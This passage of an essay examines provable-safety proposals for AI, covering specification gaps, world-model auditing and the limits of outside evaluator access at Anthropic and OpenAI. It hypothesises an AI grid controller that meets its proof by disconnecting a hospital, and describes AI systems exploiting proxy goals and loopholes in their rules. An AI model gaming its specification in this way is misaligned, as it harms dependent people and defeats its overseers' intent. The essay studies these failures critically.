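The battery's specification mentions only frequency. If the AI could also disconnect customers, it could keep the grid close to 50 hertz by cutting off a hospital whenever demand rose, and the proof would still hold. The engineers could add a rule about hospitals, but they would also have to think of patients who depend on medical equipment at home.

Proving that a chatbot is safe is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. Because human behaviour is hard to predict, they suggest including a range of possible reactions in the world model and requiring a proof that covers all of them. That works if the range is narrow, but if it includes everything a user might do, almost no useful advice will pass, since somebody could misuse it.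 Leaving out malicious users would exclude one of the main dangers from the guarantee.

Developers can replace "harm" with something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes can fail when an AI optimises for them. This risk is worse for AI than for certified products such as Infineon's key generator, which did not search for weaknesses in its requirements. An AI that pursues a goal under a set of rules may find whatever actions they allow, including some that the people who wrote the rules never considered.

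Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Such a requirement can leave out a lot. An attacker who used the ROCA flaw to factor someone's key would have valid credentials, so the attack would not violate the requirement.

Engineers can look for omissions in a specification before an accident reveals them. In the grid example, they could replace the AI with the worst controller that still passes the proof and run it in a simulation. If the simulation included batteries and hospitals, the controller would soon drain the battery or disconnect the hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having AI systems criticise proposed specifications and find cases in which two specifications conflict. Both methods would probably find many gaps, but neither can show that none remain.

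Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave this to collective deliberation, and Ammann's programme includes research on how the people affected could take part. Common Criteria is a warning, because chip manufacturers sponsor the templates that define a secure chip. AI companies know their own systems best and would probably have similar influence.

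### Who checks the world model

A proof checker can confirm that the grid stays safe if outside influences never exceed 50 millihertz per second, but not that 50 is the right number. Experts have to judge that from grid measurements, and they may be under the same pressure as certification laboratories if the AI's vendor chooses and pays them. Their judgment would be easier to check than the chip evaluators', because the vendor could publish the assumption and anyone with data on the grid could test it.

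A world model is harder to check if an AI has learned it from data and it is too large for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing whether such a model properly accounts for the models that scientists have proposed. The test would reveal conflicts with existing science, but not an effect that both the scientists and the AI had missed. A full audit by experts would be better, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank it higher, but it would take much more human work.

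Tegmark and Omohundro compare their approach to drug approval, in which companies must convince government-appointed experts. Under this arrangement, the developer would still pay for most of the evidence but would not choose who judges it. The judges would also need to confirm that the proof applies to the system actually in use, which Ammann lists as an unsolved problem when proofs pass between organisations.

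AI companies have recently begun to admit outside evaluators, who assess risks rather than check proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic gave staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can, however, redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. In November, OpenAI admitted four organisations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded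 assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people there for four months with limited access, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain those limits publicly. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the arrangement as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. These evaluators can tell the public more about the limits of their work than a chip's certification report usually does, but readers still have to trust conclusions whose evidence they cannot see.
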